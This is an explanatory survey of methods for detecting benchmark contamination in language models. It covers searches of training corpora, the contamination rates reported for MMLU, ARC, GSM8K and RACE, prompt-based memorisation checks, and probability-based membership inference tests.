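An MMLU question about the effects of giving customers more time to pay is an example of the first type, because a web page has the question, the same four options and "Ans: A". An ARC question about the best unit for distances between galaxies is an example of the third type, because the page lists the options without marking the answer. False matches mostly involve very short questions. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?", from the CommonsenseQA test, matched a page of unrelated practice sentences.

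The share of questions counted as having no answer may be too high, because answers outside the 850 characters are not counted. This could happen when an exam page has its key at the bottom, far from the question, or when the answer is on another page in the collection.

The rates below are the percentages of items that are dirty. They come from the newest version of the paper and from Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, an online bulletin that covers six of the seven crawls.

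| Test | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Six 2025 crawls, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 28.4 | 9.0–13.5 |
| ARC, Challenge Set | 1.8 | 34.1 | 3.1–11.9 |
| ARC, Easy Set | 1.3 | 31.7 | 5.4–9.5 |
| AGIEval | 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.7–9.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7–74.2 |
| SQuAD (passages) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 1.5–33.0 |
| WinoGrande | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The paper still gives two older contamination rates for DCLM-baseline, 27.7% for MMLU in its text and 5.0% for GSM8K in its main table. The detailed counts for GSM8K list 4 dirty items out of 1,000, which supports the bulletin's figure of 0.4%.

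The 28.4% rate for MMLU is close to the 24% that Godey and colleagues found in OLMo 2's training data, which includes DCLM text. It is about twenty times the highest rate that Kim and colleagues found, 1.39%, probably because they searched only a small sample of each collection. Searching a small sample can confirm that a collection contains test questions, but it will miss most of them if each has only a few copies.

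The definition of a match can matter just as much. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, chose the best-performing matching rule and threshold for each test and found substantial contamination of HellaSwag and HumanEval in the Pile, where Xu and colleagues found no dirty items from either test. The effect of the 80% threshold is particularly clear for HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible ending for a short text. Of the 1,000 HellaSwag items checked against DCLM-baseline, 341 were suspicious and none were dirty.

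### Why single crawls differ so much

A single crawl captures only part of the web. DCLM-baseline draws on about ten years of crawls, so it can include a page that only one of them collected. It is also nearly twice as large as a typical 2025 crawl, and its quality filter favours pages with solved questions. These differences could explain why ARC's Challenge Set has a far higher rate there than in any of the 2025 crawls. The Pile is older and less than a tenth of the size of DCLM-baseline. Its rate for ARC is low, as it was in GPT-3's training data from the same period, where Brown and colleagues flagged only 31 of 1,144 Challenge questions.

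Rates can also jump from one crawl to the next because a single page or dataset may contain hundreds of test items. GSM8K's rate was 0.7% in one crawl, 74.2% in the next and 7.3% in the one after that. Xu and colleagues trace most of GSM8K's dirty items to a dataset on Hugging Face, whose creators had added faulty solutions to the problems to test whether models could spot the errors. The dataset doesn't include the correct answers, so if it also caused the jump to 74.2%, that figure largely reflects question-only exposure.

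The share of SQuAD, a reading test, found in the web crawls rose from 2.7% to 33.0% between the first two crawls and had fallen to 1.5% two crawls later. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so these changes may only reflect how many copies of Wikipedia articles each crawl collected. For AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the share reached 40% in two of the crawls, but that is only 12 problems, and one page of past papers could contain them all.

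A low rate in one crawl is therefore weak evidence that a model has not been exposed to the test questions. Developers usually combine many crawls, and exposure in the combined text is at least as high as in the crawl with the highest rate, unless filtering or duplicate removal removes the pages. For GSM8K, the average rate across the six crawls is about 16%, far below the 74.2% that a model trained on all six could have encountered.

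### An earlier search through Bing

Before such indexes existed, outsiders had to rely mostly on developers' own reports, which were often incomplete. OpenAI's check for GPT-4 left out the later training stages, and Meta published contamination figures for only two of the more than 20 tests it ran on Llama 2. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, looked for a method anyone could afford. They searched for test items with Bing, then checked whether the pages they found were also in Common Crawl. This check only required looking up web addresses, so they didn't have to store the crawls. Searching for all of MMLU cost about $110, including trial runs.

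Each query combined a question with its correct answer and left out the wrong options. The team put the answer in the question's blank if there was one, and at the end otherwise. They had found that exact matching missed too many real copies, so they compared the query with the page using METEOR, a score developed for judging translations. METEOR is higher when two texts share words in the same order, and it allows for small insertions and different word forms. The team counted an item as contaminated if its METEOR recall was above 0.75 within a stretch of text no more than twice as long as the query.

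These are the results for pages from October 2020 to October 2023:

| Test | Question only | Question and answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | 5.1% | 40.6% | 45.8% |
| MMLU | 4.8% | 24.3% | 29.1% |
| ARC, Challenge Set | 4.5% | 24.1% | 28.7% |
| HellaSwag | 0.4% | 12.0% | 12.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Winogrande | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The three tests made from exams have by far the highest rates, and Winogrande, whose puzzles people wrote from scratch, has the lowest. The C-Eval figure covers only the 1,346 validation questions, whose answers are public, and not the test questions, whose answers are private. The paper's conclusion gives the highest rate as 47%, which is probably the source of the C-Eval figure that Ravaut and colleagues cite.

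Compared with pages from 2017 to 2020, the rate rose by 0.2 points for Winogrande, 0.3 for CommonsenseQA, 8.3 for HellaSwag and up to 21 for the exam-based tests. Exam questions evidently spread, but the method may exaggerate the increase because a search engine finds only pages that are still online, and more of the older pages will have disappeared.

MMLU's creators published a list of their source pages so that developers could exclude them from training data. Excluding those pages would have avoided only 1.5% of the contaminated cases that Li and colleagues found, because the links had expired and the questions had spread to other sites. Excluding every page on the listed websites would have avoided only 21%.

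Li and colleagues checked their method by comparing their results with Meta's own figures for Llama 2. They found contamination rates of 8.3% for HellaSwag and 9.7% for MMLU, while Meta reported 8.4% and 11%. The close agreement is encouraging, although two searches can flag different items and still produce the same rate.

The team then compared models' accuracy on clean items with that on items that were online with the answers. The gap was largest on C-Eval.

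| Model | C-Eval, clean items | C-Eval, question and answer online | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 67.2% | 81.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.2% | 62.9% | +6.7 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 55.1% | 58.9% | +3.8 |
| Llama-2 7B | 31.4% | 33.6% | +2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.2% | 46.1% | −1.1 |

The first three models were trained on a lot of Chinese text, while Li and colleagues treat Llama-2 and Mistral as English models. If the exposed questions were simply easier, Mistral should also have done better on them. Llama-2's score is weaker evidence because it was only a little above the 25% expected from guessing. The 14-point difference is between two groups of questions, so the inflation in Yi's score could be smaller.

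In English, Llama-2 70B scored 11.1 points higher on the exposed ARC items than on the clean ones, and 7.3 points higher on HellaSwag. MMLU showed no consistent gain. Nine of 15 models scored higher on its exposed items and six scored lower, with differences from −2.1 to +2.8 points. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports a small increase on MMLU, and the abstract of the first version, by Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), reports a minimal one.

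All 15 models did worse on MMLU questions that were online without their answers than on clean ones, in most cases by about 9 to 15 points. Seeing a question is unlikely to make a model that much worse at answering it. Li and colleagues suggest that these questions are harder, which is why nobody had posted a solution. If so, questions with posted answers may be easier than average, which would make exposure look more helpful than it is.

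### Why reading tests need a different search

Li and colleagues could not include reading tests because search engines limit query length. Searching an index avoids this limit, but reading items have other problems.

Questions in RACE average 10 words, so a typical one is too short for a search that looks for matching runs of 13 words. Adding the answer options makes the text long enough, but every 13-word run then crosses from the question into an option or from one option into the next. The match disappears if a website numbers the options differently or changes their order. The search can also miss a homework page that gives only the question and the right answer.

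Windows of 50 characters are only slightly better. The question "Why did Alice return the envelope to the postman?" has 49 characters, too few to fill one window. A checker could search for the whole question instead, but exams contain many stock questions, such as "What is the best title?", that also appear on many pages about other passages. A match for a stock question is evidence of exposure only if the same page also contains the right passage or the item's own options.

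Brown and colleagues filtered out boilerplate by ignoring any 13-word run that occurred in more than 10 training documents. This rule is risky for exam material. If dozens of exercise sites in the training data carry the Penny Black story, the search ignores it too, even though the model has had many chances to memorise it.

For reading passages, by contrast, a match may involve only the source text, as with BoolQ, because a passage that a teacher took from a newspaper may still be on the newspaper's website. Brown and colleagues found matches in GPT-3's training data for over 90% of the items in three reading tests, QuAC, SQuAD 2 and DROP. In every match they inspected, the training data contained the source text but not the questions and answers. Latxa's developers saw the same pattern and did not count such items as contaminated.

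For a RACE item, then, a checker should

1. search for the passage and calculate η
2. retrieve the documents that contain it
3. look in each document for the question and its options
4. check whether the document gives the correct answer, either next to the question or in a key.

The second step is necessary because Infini-gram mini cannot efficiently search for two strings in the same document.

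Small changes to the wording can defeat the first step. For example, this sentence retells part of the Penny Black story: "The girl looked at the envelope for a moment and then handed it back to the mailman, saying that she could not afford postage." It has 24 words and gives 17 windows of 50 characters. If a website's version has "letter" instead of "envelope", "gave" instead of "handed", "explaining" instead of "saying" and "delivery" instead of "postage", only one word in six is different, and the new version is just as useful for answering the question. But every unchanged stretch is much shorter than 50 characters, so every window contains a changed word, η is 0, and the search would classify the sentence as clean.

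The first change alone, from "envelope" to "letter", leaves 11 of the 17 windows intact, giving an η of 65%, which is classed only as "suspicious". In a full RACE passage of about 322 words, each isolated change breaks around ten windows, so six or seven well-spaced changes are enough to bring a copied passage's η below 80%. Infini-gram mini also matches exact characters, including capitalization, so a different style of quotation mark has the same effect as a changed word.

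The altered sentence shares no run of eight words with the original, so searching for shared runs of eight or 13 words would miss it. Four of the original's 20 five-word runs remain. Li and colleagues' rule would probably still catch it, because 20 of the 24 words are the same and in the same order, a recall of about 83%. An embedding search should find it too, since the meaning has hardly changed.

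### Published rates for RACE

GPT-3's developers reported in 2020 that 1,580 of the 3,498 high-school test questions in RACE (45%) and 366 of the 1,436 middle-school questions (25%) shared a run of 13 words with the training text. Almost all of these matches must involve the passages, for the reasons above. Because questions about the same passage are flagged together, the 1,580 questions may represent only about 450 passages.

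GPT-3's accuracy on the high-school questions was nearly the same for flagged items (47.0%) and clean ones (46.7%). On the middle-school questions, it was lower for flagged items (53.0%) than for clean ones (60.4%), perhaps because passages taken from published texts are harder than those that teachers write for younger pupils. Neither comparison suggests that the overlap inflated the scores, but if the matches were mostly passages without their questions, there was little for the model to memorise.

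*Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks* (2023) reports that 28.8% of RACE's high-school questions and 34.0% of its middle-school questions overlap with the language-task datasets used to train one model. The search covered only those datasets, so the figures don't measure how much of RACE is on the web. The same search flagged almost every item in another test, ANLI, mostly because its source texts also occurred in other datasets.

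No one appears to have recently published a contamination rate for RACE in web-scale training text. The Llama 3 report lists RACE in its contamination table but leaves the row blank, and Infini-gram mini's bulletin doesn't include it. Anyone can submit a test to the bulletin and choose which field to search. Two submissions would be useful for RACE, one with the passages and one with each question joined to its options. A high rate for the passages and a low one for the questions would suggest that many matches contain only the source text, although reordered options could produce the same result.

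## Testing through its answers whether a model remembers questions

Outsiders who cannot search a model's training data can still test the model itself. Several checks need only a prompt and a reply, whereas tests based on token probabilities need access that many providers do not give. These prompt-based checks look for something a model should not be able to do unless it has seen the exam question, such as reproducing the exact wording of a wrong option.

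Capable models are good at guessing, so a high success rate alone is weak evidence that a model remembers the questions. The best comparison is usually the same model's success rate on new questions in the same style, written after its training cutoff.

| What the model gets | Sign of memory | How it could happen without memory | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question with one wrong option hidden | It writes the hidden option word for word | The other options make it predictable | New items with similar options |
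| The first half of an item | It writes the second half almost word for word | The text is formulaic or famous | The same prompt without the test's name; new items |
| The options only | It writes the question | The options give the question away | Options from new items |
| An item with its options reordered | It scores lower than with the published order | It prefers certain letters | New items with the same mix of correct letters |
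| A reading question without the passage | It often picks the right option | General knowledge, or clues in the options | New questions of the same kind and quality |
| An item with a wrong answer in the key | It gives the key's answer | The error is a common misconception | Items where the error is clerical |

### Hidden options

In the second Penny Black question, a checker could replace option B with a blank, tell the model that D is correct, and ask for the missing words. If the model writes the original words, "she had no money for the postage", it has probably seen the question, because it couldn't work out an examiner's phrasing of a wrong answer from knowledge of postal history.

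Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced this check in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* and called it testset slot guessing. On MMLU, ChatGPT reproduced the hidden option exactly for 52% of questions and GPT-4 for 57%. These rates became well-known evidence of contamination, but they were measured on models from 2022 and 2023 and do not apply to current ones.

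Some wrong options are easy to guess. If a physics question offers 10 m/s, 20 m/s and 30 m/s, many people would guess that the fourth option is 40 m/s. If three options are "both rise", "both fall" and "the first rises and the second falls", the fourth is obviously "the first falls and the second rises". The chance that a model guesses an option exactly without remembering the question therefore depends on the test, and may be far above zero on some tests.

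In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) ran the check on six models from 2024 and 2025, using 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. Five of the models reproduced the hidden option exactly for 13% to 21% of questions. GPT-4o did so for 15.6%, far below the 57% that Deng and colleagues reported for its predecessor. Differences in the choice of questions, the prompt or the scoring may explain the gap as much as differences between the models.

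The sixth model, DeepSeek-R1, produced no exact matches. It also failed every time on a second task, which was to fill in a missing word from the question. The other five models did this correctly for 50% to 62% of questions. Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that DeepSeek-R1 stores the meaning of MMLU's questions without their wording. A fault in the program that read its replies seems much more likely, especially as they also record its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions as only 29.2%, barely better than guessing.

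The researchers' main result is that 72.5% of the questions show signs of memorisation, averaged over the six models. A question counts if the model either reproduces at least half the words of the hidden option or fills in the missing word. A model can do either without remembering the question, because the answer "40 m/s" shares half its words with "50 m/s", and language models are trained to predict words from their context. The researchers compared the success rate for missing words with the chance of picking the right word at random from the whole vocabulary, about 0.002%. They did not run the check on unseen questions, which would have shown how often the same models succeed by ordinary guessing.

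In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) had language models write new multiple-choice questions on machine learning and finance from textbook chapters, leaving out the books' own exercises. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly guessed hidden answer options less often on the new questions than on existing tests.

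This is better evidence of memory than a high rate on an old test alone. It is also somewhat surprising for Gemini, which wrote the new questions and might be expected to guess its own wrong options easily. But the new questions were deliberately difficult, and if their options are longer or more technical, exact matches would be rarer for that reason too. To separate the two explanations, a checker has to compare options of similar length and type, such as numbers with numbers.

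Comparing an older dataset with a newer one has the same weakness. In an experiment that Ravaut and colleagues describe, GPT-3.5 restored 33.4% of the hidden column names in Spider, an older public dataset of databases, and 13.2% of those in a newer dataset. Some of that difference could be because the newer column names are less predictable.

*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) used hidden options and two probability-based tests to screen 14 models on four benchmarks. The study contaminated models deliberately, so it needed ones that had not already seen the benchmarks. A false alarm does little harm here, because it only removes a usable model. Missing a contaminated model matters more, and hidden options can miss one that remembers the right answer to a question but cannot reproduce the wrong options.

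### Truncated items

A model that has memorised a text should be able to continue it. Golchin and Surdeanu use this to check for contamination, with a method they call guided prompting. They give the model the dataset's name and the first part of an item, then ask it for the rest. If the reply closely matches the original, they count the item as contaminated.

Exam questions contain many stock phrases, so some overlap between a model's continuation and the original text is inevitable. To measure it, the checker gives the model the same prompt with and without the dataset's name. If the model continues the text more accurately when given the name, this suggests that it has seen the text as part of that dataset. This comparison can miss questions the model learned elsewhere, such as from a homework site, because it may never have seen them under the benchmark's name. The checker therefore also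 needs to compare both results with those on new questions.

The check found almost no sign that models remembered the questions in a recent test on medical exams. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 12 models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.6 Luna, the first half of each of 180 questions. The questions came from US licensing exams (MedQA-USMLE), Indian entrance exams (MedMCQA) and a bank of practice cases (MedBullets). The researchers scored each reply with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even with other words in between. A perfect copy scores 100.

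The average was 22.4 with the dataset's name and 22.3 without it. Six models did significantly better with the name and four significantly worse. Only 10 of 2,160 replies with the name, and 4 of 2,160 without it, came close to the original wording or shared a run of 13 words with it.

These results make it unlikely that the models can recite many of the questions, but they don't exclude weaker forms of memory. A model that cannot recall a patient's age or blood pressure may still connect an unusual combination of symptoms with the right option. Developers may also have trained the model not to recite long texts.

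In a reading test such as RACE, a model that continues a passage word for word may have learned only the text the passage was taken from, not the exam. A more useful prompt gives the whole passage and the first question, then asks for the second question and its options. A model that reproduces these word for word could only have learned them from a copy of the exam page.

### From the options to the question

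Nananukul and Kejriwal also showed each model only the four options and asked it to write the question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the new question tested the same thing as the original. On 2,576 questions from the same three sources, Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8%, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9% and Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, on 9.3%.

A quarter is less surprising than it may seem for questions that describe individual patients, because four options often reveal the subject. If they are four drugs for high blood pressure, the question is probably about which one to prescribe or which one has a certain side effect. The judge did not require the same patient or words, and the accepted questions recovered only 18.5% of the original wording on average, with rarer words counting for more.

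The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 inspect 120 accepted questions twice, in independent runs. In both runs, it classed 107 as inferable from the options and standard textbook knowledge, and another 10 as not really testing what the original tested. It found no distinctive detail in either run that had to come from memory. However, the models had been told to write a minimal question without invented patient details, so they had little opportunity to show any details they remembered.

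The judge appears reliable, since it accepted 119 of 120 paraphrases of original questions and rejected all 156 deliberate mismatches. But these checks don't show how often a model can produce a match without having seen the question. Testing that would require giving the models options from newly written questions. If they also rebuilt a quarter of those questions, the original result would not be evidence of memory.

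The models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could rebuild and 81.0% of those they could not. This gap seems to reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than memory, since easy questions may be easier both to answer and to rebuild. The paper's supplement removes differences in difficulty by comparing models on the same question. In that comparison, any advantage for models that could rebuild the question could be explained by chance. However, the analysis would also hide the effect of memory on questions so widespread that every model had learned them.

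### Reordered options

A checker can test whether a model has memorised the letters in the answer key by shuffling each question's options and seeing whether the model still chooses the old letter. The checker can also change the labels, for example by replacing A to D with 1 to 4. A lower score across the whole test with the options shuffled would suggest that the model had learned the published order.

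A lower score after the answer options are reordered could also come from a bias towards certain letters. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite research showing that models have this bias and may change their answers when the options move. Suppose a model that has never seen a test answers 60 of its 100 questions correctly however the options are ordered, and always chooses C on the other 40. If C is correct for 16 of those 40, the model scores 76%. If reordering spreads the correct answers to those 40 evenly over the four letters, C is correct for only 10 and the score drops to 70%.

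One remedy is to average the score over all 23 unpublished orders of the four options, which gives a fairer comparison than any single order. But the published key in the example would still have more than its share of C's, so the checker also needs a set of new questions whose correct answers are spread over the letters as in the old test. If reordering lowers the score by six points on both sets, letter preference is enough to explain the drop. If it lowers the score by six points on the old questions and not at all on the new ones, memory of the published order is more likely.

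The checker has to leave out questions whose options depend on their order. "Both A and B" becomes wrong when A and B move, and a list of numbers that no longer runs from small to large may confuse a model slightly. Keeping such questions can lower the model's score for reasons unrelated to memory or option letters.

A score that stays the same when the answer options are reordered doesn't rule out memory, because the model may have learned the content of the correct options rather than their letters. Rewritten benchmarks such as MMLU-CF also reword the questions, which makes remembered wording less useful.

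Removing the options has a much larger effect, but for different reasons. When Nananukul and Kejriwal asked for a free answer, average accuracy on the three medical tests dropped from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost between 24 and 40 points. Many exam questions are hard to answer without the options, because a doctor could reasonably name several next steps for a patient when only one of them is listed. The options also let a model eliminate bad answers. If anything, the drop is evidence against widespread memorization of the answers, because a model that had memorized a question and the text of its correct answer should be able to give it without seeing the options.

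### Reading questions without the passage

Reading tests, unlike other exams, can be checked by leaving out the passage and giving the model only the question and its options. A well-made reading question should be impossible to answer this way, so a correct answer may mean that the model remembers the item. The check is easy to run on thousands of RACE questions and needs no judge, because the model still answers with a letter.

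Random guessing, at 25%, is the wrong comparison because a model can do better than that without remembering the questions. General knowledge is enough to answer some, such as the one about Sir Rowland Hill, and may partly explain why GPT-4 did so well on SAT English questions without their passages. The options may also contain clues that require no knowledge of the subject, for example if the correct one is longer or more carefully worded than the rest. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite work in which models given only the options often did better than they would have by always choosing the most common answer.

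The control is a set of new reading questions, which the model also answers without the passages. They should come from similar teachers and exams and use the same kinds of passages. Many RACE questions have flaws, so the new questions should be about as flawed. If they are better made, they will be harder to answer without the passages, and the model will seem to have memorised the old ones. To estimate how much the flaws matter, the checker could have people answer both sets without the passages.

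The new set also has to be fairly large. With 200 new questions and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about seven points either way, and it is larger if several questions share a passage. A model that scores 55% on RACE and 50% on the new questions may therefore not remember anything, but a 20-point difference would be hard to attribute to chance.

A question is more informative when its answer is hard to guess without the passage. In the second Penny Black question, a reader without the story would probably choose B, since being unable to pay is the obvious reason to hand back a letter. The correct answer, D, makes sense only to someone who knows about the signs on the envelope. General knowledge can't easily explain why a model would pick D without the passage and still pick the same answer after the options are reordered. The checker can collect such questions by first asking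 people, or a small model with known training data, to guess the answers without the passage, then keeping the questions where most guesses are wrong.

It is also best to ask about one question at a time, because questions on the same passage give away parts of it. The fifth Penny Black question reveals that postage was high, and a model that sees all five at once can work out much of the plot.

Even clear evidence of memory from this check isn't enough to work out how much a normal score is inflated, because in the real test the model also has the passage.

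### Wrong answers in the key

Mistakes in an answer key can help test for contamination. A model that reasons well should answer those questions correctly, so a model that regularly gives the key's wrong answers was probably trained on the key.

Nananukul and Kejriwal cite an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions, or around a thousand, contain errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which introduced a reviewed and corrected set of questions called MMLU-Redux, found many kinds of error, from ambiguous questions to copying errors where the original source gives B as the answer and MMLU gives C.

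A preprint released on December 1, 2026 by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder shows how leading models respond to such errors. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, but the key had a different one. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) summarises the preprint.

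The answer key was wrong for 63 of the 69 questions, and the other six remain unresolved. The MMLU-Redux review had already identified 34 of the errors, and Yue and Vance found the other 29. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 cases. In one of the other two cases, no option was fully correct, and in the other the experts preferred a third option.

One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. The answer key lists both as falling. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. This is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

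None of the models repeated MMLU's key on these 69 questions, but they may still have memorised its answers to other questions. Yue and Vance were looking for errors in the key, so they selected questions on which all the models disagreed with it. If even one model had repeated the key's wrong answer to a question, that question would have been excluded.

Agreement on the correct answer doesn't rule out exposure to these 69 questions either. A model might have learned a question from its original source, where the answer was right, or from MMLU-Redux, which published corrections for 34 of them. It might also have seen the wrong key and reached a better answer by reasoning. The MMLU-Redux corrections cannot have helped with the 29 newly found errors, and reasoning is a natural explanation for the correct answers on most of those.

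This selection left out questions that are more useful for detecting memory. The 5,406 questions included 85 whose answer keys MMLU-Redux had already corrected. All 12 models agreed on an answer different from the old key's on only 34 of these. On the other 51, at least one model gave the old key's wrong answer or the models disagreed. Counting how often each model gives the old key's answer on all 85 would test memory directly.

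The count needs a comparison, because the wrong answer in a key is often one that people find tempting. Someone who forgets about consumption will say that GDP falls, whether or not they have seen the key. Models also tend to choose the same wrong options. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models both answered a question from an image-based test wrongly, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% after the pairing of questions was shuffled. A model can therefore share an error with the key, or with another model, without having learned it from the same source.

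Copying errors avoid this problem. If someone typed C instead of B, the wrong letter has nothing to do with how tempting option C is. The rate expected without memory is then easy to estimate:

expected rate = (1 − accuracy) / 3.

A model that answers 85% of such questions correctly should choose the key's wrong letter about 5% of the time, or two or three times in 50 questions. Matching the key's wrong letter on seven or more would happen by chance in only about one test in a hundred. These errors also indicate which copy the model learned from. If it gives C where the original source gives B, it probably saw MMLU's own files or something derived from them.

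Unanswerable questions can be used in a similar way. Nananukul and Kejriwal found 107 medical questions that all 12 models got wrong, including one that refers to a missing figure and one whose correct option is garbled. On 94 of them, at least eight models chose the same answer over the one in the key. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the keys in two stages and judged 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than another option, though it may share some of the other models' mistakes. Again, the researchers selected these questions because every model failed them, so the failures are little evidence about memory. A model that got many garbled or incomplete questions right would give much more reason to suspect that it remembered them.

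Faulty answer keys also lower the scores of models that answer correctly, whereas contamination raises scores. After researchers revised the faulty questions in a benchmark discussed in *Fantastic Bugs* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place. On an uncorrected test, a model that remembers the key's errors can therefore outscore one that knows the subject better.

### When several checks agree

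Two of the 2026 studies combine several checks and reach nearly opposite conclusions. Nananukul and Kejriwal think familiarity adds a little to medical scores but does not explain most of them. Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that memorisation of MMLU is pervasive. The two teams tested different exams and models, but they differ more in how they interpret a positive result.

In the medical study, the checks gave conflicting results. A model's rate of rebuilt questions had almost no correlation with how much the dataset's name helped it complete them (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match), although the two should be related if both measured memory. The rate of rebuilt questions correlated closely with ordinary accuracy (0.87), which suggests that rebuilding mainly measures ability. The completion test, which is harder to pass by guessing, found little sign of memory.

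Reddy M and Karmakar added a web search and a rewording test to their hidden-option test. The search found copies of 13.8% of the 513 questions. For the rewording test, GPT-4o wrote two new versions of each of 100 other questions, one a paraphrase and one that described people and things indirectly instead of naming them. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

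A fall like this could come from memory of the original wording, but rewording can also make a question harder or introduce mistakes, particularly when it replaces names with descriptions. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, scored 8.9 points higher on the paraphrases than on the originals. Applying the same rewording to questions the models have not seen would show how much of the fall is unrelated to memory. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by model gives an average of 7.0 points for the indirect versions and its breakdown by subject gives 11.5.

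The researchers argue that the three methods confirm each other because they identify the same subjects. The web search and the hidden-option test both rank science and technology first among four broad groups of subjects, but options in those subjects are often numbers or short formulas, which are easier to guess. The link to the rewording test is weaker. Law had one of the two largest falls on that test, 19.8 points, but the evidence that law questions are widely exposed rests partly on a 44.4% rate for professional accounting, which is four questions out of nine.

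Comparing individual questions would be more convincing than comparing subject groups. The web search found copies of about 71 of the 513 questions. If the models have memorized what is online, they should reproduce the hidden options of those questions more often than those of the rest, after adjusting for how easy the options are to guess.

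## Statistical tests based on the model's probabilities

A model's answers reveal memory of a test only if the memory is strong enough to change what the model writes. Weaker memory can still affect the probabilities the model assigns to text, and several statistical tests use those probabilities to detect it. The checker supplies a text and reads off the probability the model gives each token, which is possible for any model with published weights.

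### Why seen text tends to score higher

A model processes a text from left to right and gives every possible next token a probability. In the Penny Black story, it might give "Brown" a probability of 2% after "Alice", because many surnames are possible, and "postage" 40% after "could not afford the". Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives the probability of the whole text. That number is tiny for anything longer than a sentence, so researchers take the logarithm of each probability and average the logarithms. The closer this average is to zero, the more predictable the text is to the model.

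Training raises this score directly, because it makes the tokens of each training text more probable. A text from the training data therefore tends to score higher than an equally ordinary text that wasn't in it.

It is hard to judge which texts are equally ordinary. Any model trained on a few exams will assign a high probability to "Which of the following is the best title for the passage?", even if it was not trained on the exam in question. Membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data, has to separate the effect of training on the text from the effect of the text being predictable anyway.

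### Min-K%: looking at the least likely tokens

Min-K% deals with predictability by ignoring the tokens that are easy to predict. It takes the model's probability for each token in a text and averages the log probabilities of the least likely tokens. If this average is above a threshold, the checker counts the text as seen. According to *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025), the method assumes that texts from the training data contain no tokens with very low probabilities.

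Suppose the four least likely tokens in a sentence have probabilities of 1%, 2%, 2% and 5%. Their average log probability is −3.9. If the model had trained on the sentence, the same tokens might have probabilities of 10%, 20%, 20% and 25%, with an average of −1.7. A threshold of −3 would separate the two cases, but the right threshold depends on the model and the kind of text. To set it, the checker needs some texts that were certainly in the model's training data and some that certainly weren't.

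Researchers usually measure such a test by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. Zawalski and colleagues scored whole datasets this way, using 13 models with known training data. The plain average log probability reached 75.7% and Min-K% reached 78.5%. A variant that gives less credit to repetitive text, based on how well a compression program can shrink it, reached 89.6%.

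### The item-order test

The test by Oren and colleagues (2023) needs no unseen texts. As Zawalski and colleagues summarise it, the test compares the model's probabilities for a benchmark's items in their published order with those for the same items in random order. The assumption is that only a model that has seen the benchmark will favour the published order.

A checker could, for example, compare the probability a model assigns to the file in its published order with the probabilities it assigns to 99 random orders. For a model that has never seen the file, the published order is just one of 100, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five most probable. If it is among those five, the checker can report evidence of exposure at the 5% level.

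This reasoning works only if the published order is arbitrary. Exam papers often run from easy questions to hard ones, and the questions on a reading passage tend to follow the order of the text. A model could assign such an order a higher probability without having seen it. For RACE, a checker should therefore shuffle whole passages and keep each passage's questions in their original order.

The test also detects only exposure to the passages in the benchmark's order. A model trained on RACE's own files may have learned which passage follows which, but if it learned the same passages from the Chinese exam websites, it saw them in a different order and the test would probably find nothing. For a benchmark made from old exams, the test can support a claim that the benchmark's files were in the training data, but it can't show that the questions were absent.

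### Dataset inference

A single text gives only a weak signal of whether a model was trained on it. Dataset inference, introduced by Maini and colleagues in 2024, combines the signals from many texts to test whether the model was trained on the set as a whole. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) describes the procedure.

The checker needs a suspect set, such as a benchmark's items, and a comparison set that the model was certainly not trained on. A program calculates 52 membership scores for each text, including Min-K% and the effect of replacing words with synonyms. Using half of each set, the program finds the combination of scores that best separates suspect texts from comparison texts. It then uses this combination to test whether the suspect texts in the other half look more like training data than the comparison texts do. If a difference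 this large would occur by chance less than 10% of the time, the method classifies the suspect set as part of the model's training data.

The calculation is valid only if the two sets are alike in everything except exposure, as they would be if one pool of texts had been split at random. Otherwise the program may learn to detect a difference in topic or difficulty and misidentify it as exposure.

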